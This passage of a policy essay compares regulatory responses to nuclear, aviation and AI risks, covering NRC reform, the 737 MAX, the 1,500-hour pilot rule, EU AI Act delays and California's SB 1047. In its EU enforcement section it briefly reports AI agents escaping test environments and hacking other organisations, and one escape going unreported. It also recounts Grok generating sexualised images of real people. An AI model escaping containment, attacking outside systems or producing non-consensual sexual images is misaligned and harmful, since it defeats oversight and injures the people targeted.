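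| Could officials revise the response later? | Yes, rule by rule | Only with great difficulty |

The last row probably matters most. The NRC could drop a requirement that proved useless, and in the 1980s it adopted a rule that generally required it to justify the cost of new demands on existing plants. A government cannot bring back a reactor that it has let companies dismantle. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014) lists many responses short of a ban, including better monitoring, tougher standards, higher penalties and research on new technology. Most of them would have let Germany reduce the risk while it learned more.

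The American response also caused hidden harm. Neidell and colleagues cite research by Edson Severnini showing that reactor closures after Three Mile Island increased particle pollution in the United States. Rules that make nuclear power too expensive to build can do similar damage, but more slowly and less noticeably.

### The reaction against the NRC

That argument gained support in Washington as politicians looked for low-carbon electricity and, more recently, power for data centres. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The Act required the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. It also cut review fees for developers of advanced reactors and sped up licensing for some new reactors at existing sites.

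President Trump went much further in an executive order of May 2025. He told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on continued operation of existing ones within a year. He also called for the agency to give its independent panel of safety experts a smaller role and to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation adds some cancer risk. The following month, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, before Hanson's term ended.

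The order gave the NRC until February 2026 to propose a wholesale revision of its rules and until 23 November 2026 to complete it. Reviews had already become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 first scheduled, and the commission approved construction in March 2026. The effect on accidents will take far longer to see. Even a rule that the NRC completed well before the deadline has been in effect for only months, and serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little.

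Supporters of the changes have good evidence that the old process was slow and expensive. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first design for approval, and the NRC's review took more than three years. Delay can also cause deaths if fossil fuels supply the electricity instead. S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023) reports that researchers at MIT and the University of California, Davis, estimated that closing every American reactor would cause 5,200 extra deaths a year from air pollution. A new reactor would save fewer lives than the per-reactor average implied by that estimate if it replaced gas or solar power instead of coal.

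Critics reply that licensing is not the main reason for high costs. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost roughly $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and finished about seven years late. The builders had started with an incomplete design, received faulty parts, and lost their main contractor to bankruptcy, none of which faster licensing would have fixed.

The critics worry more that a fixed deadline, combined with the threat of dismissal, will push the NRC to approve designs before its staff have resolved their doubts. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon its assumption about low doses of radiation because it found too little evidence to justify a change. The Kemeny Commission had also warned about a regulator preoccupied with licensing.

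The case for the 2024 law is stronger than the case for the whole 2025 order. Lower fees and faster paperwork can save money without changing how safe a reactor has to be, and Congress can easily adjust them. Looser radiation limits and reviewers with less independence could make accidents more likely or more harmful. Nuclear companies also have reason to worry about this, because a serious accident at one new reactor could revive public opposition to all of them.

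## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1,500-hour pilot rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both writes the safety rules for American reactors and investigates most of their accidents. In aviation, Congress gives these jobs to separate agencies, and a third collects confidential reports of near misses. This system has probably helped make flying very safe. But regulators still did too little about the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, and Congress passed a rule on pilots' experience that crash investigators had not asked for.

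### From a crash to a rule

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline crashes in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. It must respond to each NTSB recommendation addressed to it, and although it can refuse, it often agrees. Senator Grassley, a Republican, counts 40 new regulations after a TWA jumbo jet exploded in 1996, many of them the direct result of NTSB recommendations.

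The FAA approves aircraft designs and airline procedures, so its own investigators might have to blame colleagues for a crash. The NTSB has no rules of its own to defend, but it also doesn't have to weigh the cost of what it recommends, so the FAA sometimes has good reason to refuse. In 2010, lawmakers proposed making NTSB recommendations compulsory, as AVweb's *Colgan Air, FAA, Lawmakers Respond To NTSB Findings* reported, but Congress left the FAA free to decide whether to adopt them.

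Near-miss reporting grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

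The FAA started a safety reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this does not cover crimes or accidents. The program has received more than two million reports.

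Near-miss data prevent a crash only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that the FAA already had data on 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near the airport.

### An estimate of 15 more crashes

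On 29 October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s. The software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor was faulty, so the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

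The same aircraft had a near miss the day before. Its crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS was using. Their maintenance report left out much of what had happened, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle this kind of fault. In December, its staff predicted that unless Boeing fixed MCAS, an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years even with the reminder, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Columbian gives the exact figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. The FAA must normally order action when the estimate exceeds 0.02 crashes, and this one was 770 times that threshold.

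Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the figure for deaths comes from the FAA. A hearing record published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) reproduces the agency's form, which gives 2,920.9 deaths, or about 190 per crash. That is plausible for a well-filled 737 and a few people on the ground.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The danger before then looked far smaller than the estimate of 15.4 crashes suggests, because that estimate covers 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. This works out to one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven and a half months add up to 250 aircraft-years, which implies roughly a 3% chance of another crash before the fix.

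That reassuring figure depends on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The chance of a crash before July would be about 24% if one in ten failed, and 74% if half did.

Little evidence supported the one-in-100 figure. Only two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed and the other had a third pilot to help. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. FAA guidance expects a response within four seconds. The House committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that in a separate analysis he had also settled on one in 100, after several pilots gave him wildly different guesses.

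The FAA therefore underreacted, even given only what it knew in December 2018. If grounding the fleet seemed too expensive, it could at least have tested ordinary airline crews in a simulator before relying on them to prevent a crash. Instead, in February 2019, FAA officials told two senior members of the House committee that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar MCAS failure, killing 157 people. China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA said it saw no basis for doing so, then grounded the fleet on 13 March after Boeing showed it new evidence linking the crashes.

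Reporters disagree on what a 2023 official review revealed about those three days. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that senior officials overruled engineers who urged an immediate grounding. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says officials were waiting for more detailed data and did not override an internal recommendation. In both accounts, the FAA wanted stronger evidence to ground the aircraft than to keep it flying.

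### The certification law of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. By then the House committee had investigated for 18 months, and the FAA had just cleared a redesigned MAX to fly again. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for approving the original MAX. Stricter enforcement of that process would therefore not have been enough.

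The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that could cause a crash, and gives the agency more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf. It also ordered an outside review of the method behind the estimate of 15 crashes. The National Academies of Sciences did the review and, according to The Columbian, made 13 recommendations, including independent checks on major estimates and guidance on uncertain assumptions. The reviewers found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The FAA refused to discuss its MAX analysis with the reviewers.

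Congress softened one part of the law before it took full effect. Starting at the end of 2022, the FAA was to approve new airliners only if they had a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline, so Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. That October the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the FAA had not ensured that Boeing and its suppliers could make parts that matched the approved design. The FAA had also never assessed how well Boeing's internal safety system worked. The 2020 law mainly concerned how the FAA approves designs, so a manufacturing failure is only partial evidence against it.

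The FAA has since returned some of Boeing's powers. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for new 787s. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months in which both had similar results, the FAA (2026) announced in July 2026 that Boeing could issue all of them again. This was a sensible way to test whether to relax a restriction, because the FAA could compare Boeing's work with its own. But the test covered how well Boeing builds aircraft, so it provides little evidence about whether the FAA would now catch another bad assumption in a design.

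### The Colgan Air crash and a number from Congress

The 1,500-hour rule came from a different kind of accident. On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight approaching Buffalo, New York, flew too slowly, and a stall warning shook the captain's controls. The captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. All 49 people on board and one on the ground died.

The pilots did not obviously lack flying time. In *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*, the NTSB told senators that the captain had flown 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244. The captain had failed three flight tests before joining Colgan, although he passed each after more training. The Air Current recounts that the NTSB also found that both pilots had slept badly.

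The NTSB sent the FAA more than 20 recommendations on subjects such as stall training, fatigue, pilots' records and extra help for weak pilots. None was to set a minimum number of flight hours.

In July 2010 the FAA was still asking an advisory committee how many flight hours first officers should need and whether classroom training could replace some of them (FAA, 2010). Congress settled the number within weeks, after a determined campaign by the victims' families. Its law required first officers, who could previously start with about 250 hours, to hold the same licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500. When the rule took effect in 2013, the FAA allowed military pilots to qualify with 750 hours and graduates of four-year aviation degrees with 1,000.

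### Do 1,500 hours make a pilot safer?

The Families of Flight 3407's *Group Cites Past Efforts to Weaken Pilot Training Requirements* (2025) defends the full requirement against an airline's claim that its own course was as rigorous as military training. ALPA (2026), the main American pilots' union, says the rule transformed airline safety. The rule requires specific kinds of practice, including 100 hours of flying at night and 75 on instruments, which pilots need when they can't see where they are going. A fixed minimum also stops airlines from hiring beginners to save money. The union also has a financial interest in the rule, since making pilots scarcer tends to raise their pay.

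Supporters also point out that the Colgan first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours when the airline hired her, including only six in real instrument conditions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Of her 2,244 hours, 774 were in the type of aircraft that crashed, which leaves 1,470 from before she was hired. More practice in bad weather might have helped her, but the rule would have delayed her by only about 30 hours of flying.

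The 1,500-hour rule can explain only part of the US airline safety record since the Colgan crash. From that crash until January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, but the rule took effect more than four years into that period. The 2010 law also brought better training, stricter limits on working hours and other changes, which contributed to the record in the later years.

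The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, examined fatal regional airline crashes from before the rule and found three, including Colgan, in which the pilots' skills were in question. All six pilots had more than 1,500 hours at the time. Three crashes are too few to show that experience doesn't matter, but there is no sign that the 1,500-hour minimum would have prevented these.

In a 2010 study, researchers at several American aviation universities compared the backgrounds of 2,156 new regional airline pilots with their performance in training. The best performers included pilots with 500–1,000 flight hours, and those with more than 1,500 did no better. The study measured performance in training, not safety in the air, and airlines may have hired only the most promising of the less experienced applicants. Aviation schools also benefit if their graduates can qualify sooner. Still,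 European airlines hire first officers with a few hundred hours after intensive training, and have a safety record similar to that of American airlines.

Regional airlines make the same argument. Republic Airways asked the FAA in 2022 to let graduates of its own academy qualify with 750 hours, the military minimum. The airline claimed its programme would be safer than the military route, according to AVweb's *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition*. The FAA refused, partly because it thought an exemption for one airline was the wrong way to lower the minimum. In May 2024 an FAA advisory committee also set out a route into the airlines that includes simulator training and classroom study (ACT ARC, 2024).

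The airlines' claim that the rule deprives small towns of flights is harder to assess. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that one large airline had to withdraw regional flights from 29 airports in 2022. But bigger airlines were hiring regional pilots to fill vacancies after the pandemic, and small airports had been losing flights for 20 years for other reasons. The pilot shortage has since eased. Average pay for new regional first officers rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, which helped airlines keep them but made small routes more expensive to run.

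The best evidence therefore supports good training more strongly than it supports the 1,500-hour minimum. Experience may well make pilots safer, but nobody has shown that the minimum prevents enough accidents to justify its cost.

### Why the rule survived

Congress had a good opportunity to change the rule when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024. In June 2023, a Senate committee postponed its vote on the bill because two members wanted to give pilots more credit for structured training. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a former army helicopter pilot, warned colleagues that they would have blood on their hands after the next crash. Congress dropped that idea and a proposal to count more simulator time, and kept the 1,500-hour requirement.

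The politics favoured keeping the rule whatever its effect on safety. The families drew sympathy, were well organised, and had allies in a powerful union and in Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The people who might gain from a change, such as future pilots and travellers in small towns, were scattered. A legislator who relaxed the rule could expect blame for any later crash involving an inexperienced pilot, but nobody would know which flights or lives a better rule had saved. Several close calls on runways in early 2023 increased the political risk of appearing lax about safety. The rule also had no expiry date, so its supporters only had to block changes.

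The 2024 law created a new training programme for some pilots who qualify with fewer hours. The FAA had to set the requirements by November 2024 but, as of GAO's April 2026 report, had not issued them and had no date for doing so.

*What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?* (Cowley, 2026) describes the rule as still in force in July 2026. Its future depends partly on Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic Airways when it asked for the exemption and has led the FAA since July 2025. He called the rule "largely inflexible and arbitrary" in 2014, as Plane & Pilot's *Bedford Confirmed to Lead FAA Amid Turmoil* notes, and would not promise senators that he would keep it. Schumer warns that the 2010 law lets the FAA's head give pilots credit for training, which could weaken the requirement without a vote in Congress. Allowing some of this credit could improve the rule if the FAA first tested whether the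 training works as well as the hours it replaces.

Another part of the 2010 law shows that a rule's survival is poor evidence of its merit. Congress told the FAA to build a database of pilots' records so that airlines could spot applicants who had repeatedly failed tests. The database addressed a weakness the NTSB had warned about since 1995, but the FAA did not issue the final rule until 2021. In February 2019, an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas, killing three people, after its first officer reacted wrongly to an accidental change of flight mode. The first officer had about 5,000 hours, more than three times the minimum, and had hidden from Atlas his failures at earlier airlines. The NTSB listed the FAA's delay in building the database among the causes.

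## The EU AI Act: late additions, postponed duties and new enforcement

Like the US Congress, which ordered a pilot database that the FAA took 11 years to finish, the European Union has found it easier to pass duties than to put them into effect. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, was the world's first attempt at a comprehensive law on AI. Legislators prepared its rules for risky uses over several years, then added a chapter on powerful models after the release of ChatGPT. In July 2026, they postponed most of the rules for risky uses, days before those rules were due to apply. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

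### The 2021 proposal

No single accident prompted the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published an AI strategy in 2018, asked an expert group for ethics guidelines and consulted the public before proposing the law on 21 April 2021. If this was a risk-regulation reflex at all, it was the slow drift towards more precautions that Van Tol describes.

The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022) describes its four tiers.

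| Risk tier | Examples | What the proposal required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation | A ban |
| High | Software for hiring or policing; safety parts of regulated products | Human oversight, transparency and other checks |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Nothing, though companies could follow voluntary codes |

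### What the tiers rested on

Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that the Commission had largely chosen this approach before it gathered evidence. Its main consultation, in 2020, drew 1,216 responses, and 42 of the 60 questions had preset answers. About 38% of respondents agreed that new rules should focus on high-risk systems, while 27% disagreed. Only 22% endorsed the Commission's definition of high risk. In their written comments, respondents tended to prefer separate rules for each industry, but the Commission proposed one law for all industries.

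Among respondents who took a side on the definition, supporters outnumbered opponents by almost five to one. The overall result looks more negative because 63% of respondents skipped the question. The results of a smaller consultation, with 131 responses, were also more favorable to the Commission. About 45% wanted binding rules only for high-risk systems, and fewer than 5% saw no need for a new law.

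A bigger problem is that consultations collect opinions, so even unanimous responses would not have shown the Commission how often hiring software discriminates. Ebers (2024) notes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission itself admitted that robust evidence of harm was scarce. Parliament and the national governments later added more banned and high-risk uses, with little or no explanation for their choices.

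Ebers, whose research had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, favours risk-based regulation but argues that parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. The Act relies on fixed lists, so a tool that only finds duplicate records can count as high-risk because of the sector it is used in, and its provider then has to document why it should be exempt. A health app that gives bad advice may face almost no duties if it does not qualify as a medical device. But fixed lists do let a company look up its duties before it builds anything.

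Ebers also objects that the Act considers risks without weighing them against benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. Under that law, a diagnostic tool that nobody can fully explain may still be acceptable if it is more accurate than the alternatives. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off.

### The case for acting before harm occurs

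The strongest reason to legislate without good evidence is that waiting might not have produced any. When a program unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant seldom learns that a program was involved. Such cases rarely make the news, and nobody counts them, so the availability heuristic leads people to overlook them. A law that requires companies to test their systems, keep records and report serious incidents starts to produce the missing evidence.

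Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, writes that regulators of a new technology tend either to act fast on too little information or to wait so long that people go unprotected. EU courts allow some preventive rules on weak evidence, but according to Grozdanovski and De Cooman, officials still have to gather and assess whatever evidence exists.

These arguments make a stronger case for record-keeping and incident reports than for detailed requirements for each product. Reports are fairly cheap and help officials correct mistakes, while a detailed requirement aimed at the wrong products imposes costs without preventing much harm.

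### The chapter added after ChatGPT

Sorting AI systems by use became harder after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the same model could write a poem, fix a program or assess a job application. Legislators reworked the proposal to cover general-purpose models, whatever people used them for.

In November 2023, a few weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to soften this chapter. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation" of the models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They wanted binding rules only for the uses of AI. France had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Parliament insisted on binding duties for the most powerful models, and negotiators agreed on a compromise in December.

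Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The dangers they have to address include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

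The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure California later chose. A common estimate of training computation is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the tokens to 20 trillion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

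Ebers points out that risk also depends on a model's design, training quality and use, and that some models below the threshold can be just as risky as larger ones. He adds that France and Germany successfully lobbied for a threshold that would spare their two start-ups. These are good reasons to treat the number as a rough filter, as the Act largely does. A company can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky or change the threshold without a new law. The number is also practical because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

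The three governments therefore failed to make the chapter voluntary, but part of their idea survived in a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Unlike the scheme in the joint paper, the code supplements binding duties that the Commission can enforce with fines.

### Why legislators postponed the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems depended on technical standards that were not ready in time. The Act requires such systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to define what that means. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and many countries had not set up the authorities to supervise these systems.

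In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to postpone and simplify parts of the Act. More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules. The national governments backed the amendment. A statement from their side, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives competitiveness and legal certainty as the reasons.

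Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the conservative ECR group abstained because it wanted to loosen the rules further, and that several other groups also thought the changes did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and did not need to reopen the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

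| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudification apps | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
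| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

### Repair or retreat?

The official explanation for the delay is mostly convincing. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that compliance became more expensive than expected because standards and supervisors were missing. Without the delay, many companies would have paid for work that they might have had to redo once the standards appeared. Nuclear builders in the United States faced a similar problem when rules changed during construction.

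Legislators also kept most of the Act's substance. According to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), the amendment mainly moves dates, and its other relief is more limited than expected. Some of that relief fixes faults like those Ebers described. For instance, software that only makes a product more convenient no longer risks counting as a safety component. The amendment also strengthens enforcement by giving the Commission's AI Office more authority over systems that companies build on their own models.

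Other changes loosened the Act's requirements. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support this. Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, which now falls under the separate law on machines. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028, and how much protection is lost depends on how well it does so.

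The delay will also have some permanent effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A hiring program first sold to private employers in November 2027 can therefore escape duties that would have covered it under the original timetable. Frequent software updates should limit the number of such cases, but the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements.

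The postponement was therefore mainly a repair, though it will leave people judged by these older systems worse off. It could still turn into a retreat. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty but does not ensure that the standards will be ready in time. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, repeated delays for the smallest companies ended in a permanent exemption.

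### From Grok to a ban

The ban on nudification apps has a much clearer trigger. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature in January 2026. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

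The Digital Omnibus was already before Parliament, so legislators could add a ban without proposing a new law. Two parliamentary committees backed it on 18 March, and the full Parliament adopted it as part of its negotiating position on 26 March. Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the governments followed on 29 June. It became law on 27 July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal broke.

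This was quick for the EU, but legislators took enough time to define what they were banning. The law bans systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. A ban on purpose-built apps alone would have missed Grok, which is a general chatbot. The ban on non-consensual images does not cover cartoons.

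In this case, a public scandal led lawmakers to correct a mistake in the original plan. The 2021 proposal put deepfakes in the limited-risk tier and required only that they be labelled as fake. A label does little for someone whose fake nude picture is circulating among classmates. The new ban does not look like an overreaction, because it targets a harm that had demonstrably occurred and companies can comply by using filters and other safeguards that many already have. It is too new for anyone to know whether it works. Even the Greens and the Left, who opposed reopening the Act, welcomed the ban.

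### Enforcement begins

The amendment did not change the timetable for the chapter on general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to soften. The chapter's duties had applied for a year before the Commission could punish violations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

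The Commission has limited capacity to use these powers. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act (Stieffatre, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). Under the amendment, the Commission should give the office enough money and permanent staff, but the amount is left to the normal budget process. A shortage of money can stall a law that is fully in force, as it did with Superfund.

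The first big test of enforcement concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

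The companies may have a strong legal defence because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that this exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned, officially approved trials with human participants. An agent that breaks out of a closed test fits neither the exemption nor the exclusion well.

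The Commission says providers of the most advanced models must manage risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, the companies' possible offence was assessing the risks badly, even though they were doing research at the time. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found experts divided. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said the Act is hard to apply to unreleased models because it is built like a product law, around the moment when something goes on sale.

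The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better. A duty to prevent loss of control would achieve little if it began only at release, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. But the companies have a serious argument based on the exemption's wording, and a court might accept it. Their argument would be weaker if the model under test was already on sale, since the exemption covers only what happens before sale.

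Even if the Commission wins, it will have to choose its penalties carefully. Heavy fines for accidents that companies disclosed themselves could discourage both disclosure and testing before release, which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called "key to reducing risk" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The FAA's waiver of penalties for promptly reported mistakes is a possible model, although it does not cover accidents.

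The Commission may already have a better target for enforcement. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required about a separate escape in May 2026. Penalizing this failure would give companies a reason to report the next escape, whatever the courts decide about the tests.

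## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the law that replaced it

California's legislators also tried to regulate the most powerful AI models, acting on warnings alone because no AI system had yet caused a disaster. They passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53. That law has kept its political support, but by December 2026 it did not cover some of the most capable models.

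### From open letters to a bill

Statements by well-known people started this cascade, rather than a striking event like those in the cascades Kuran and Sunstein describe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Two months later, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

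Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

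The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a repeat.

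The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action backed the bill, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. The bill still passed easily, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

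### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main objections to the bill's scope. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

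The first objection implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. Neither explains why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, since that law uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and its requirements depend no more on how people use a model. The main difference is that SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, so the first bill's heavier duties, or the opposition they provoked, probably mattered more than its scope.

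### Did alarm defeat the bill?

In *2024*, an article for Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blames the backlash on the people who raised the alarm, arguing that their predictions in 2023 of human extinction led to extreme proposals. One campaigner wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A report by the company Gladstone AI, paid for by the US government, suggested jail for people who released certain powerful models. In Weiss-Blatt's account, SB 1047 was vague and strict because it came out of the same movement, and it united academics and start-ups against it.

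The order of events is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish the cause. Legislators passed the bill by about three to one, so most of them had not turned against it. Companies facing audits and large penalties also had reason to fight the bill, however calmly its supporters spoke. Patashnik likewise stresses the losses a policy imposes in his research on backlash. The extreme proposals probably helped opponents by making harsh readings of the bill sound plausible.

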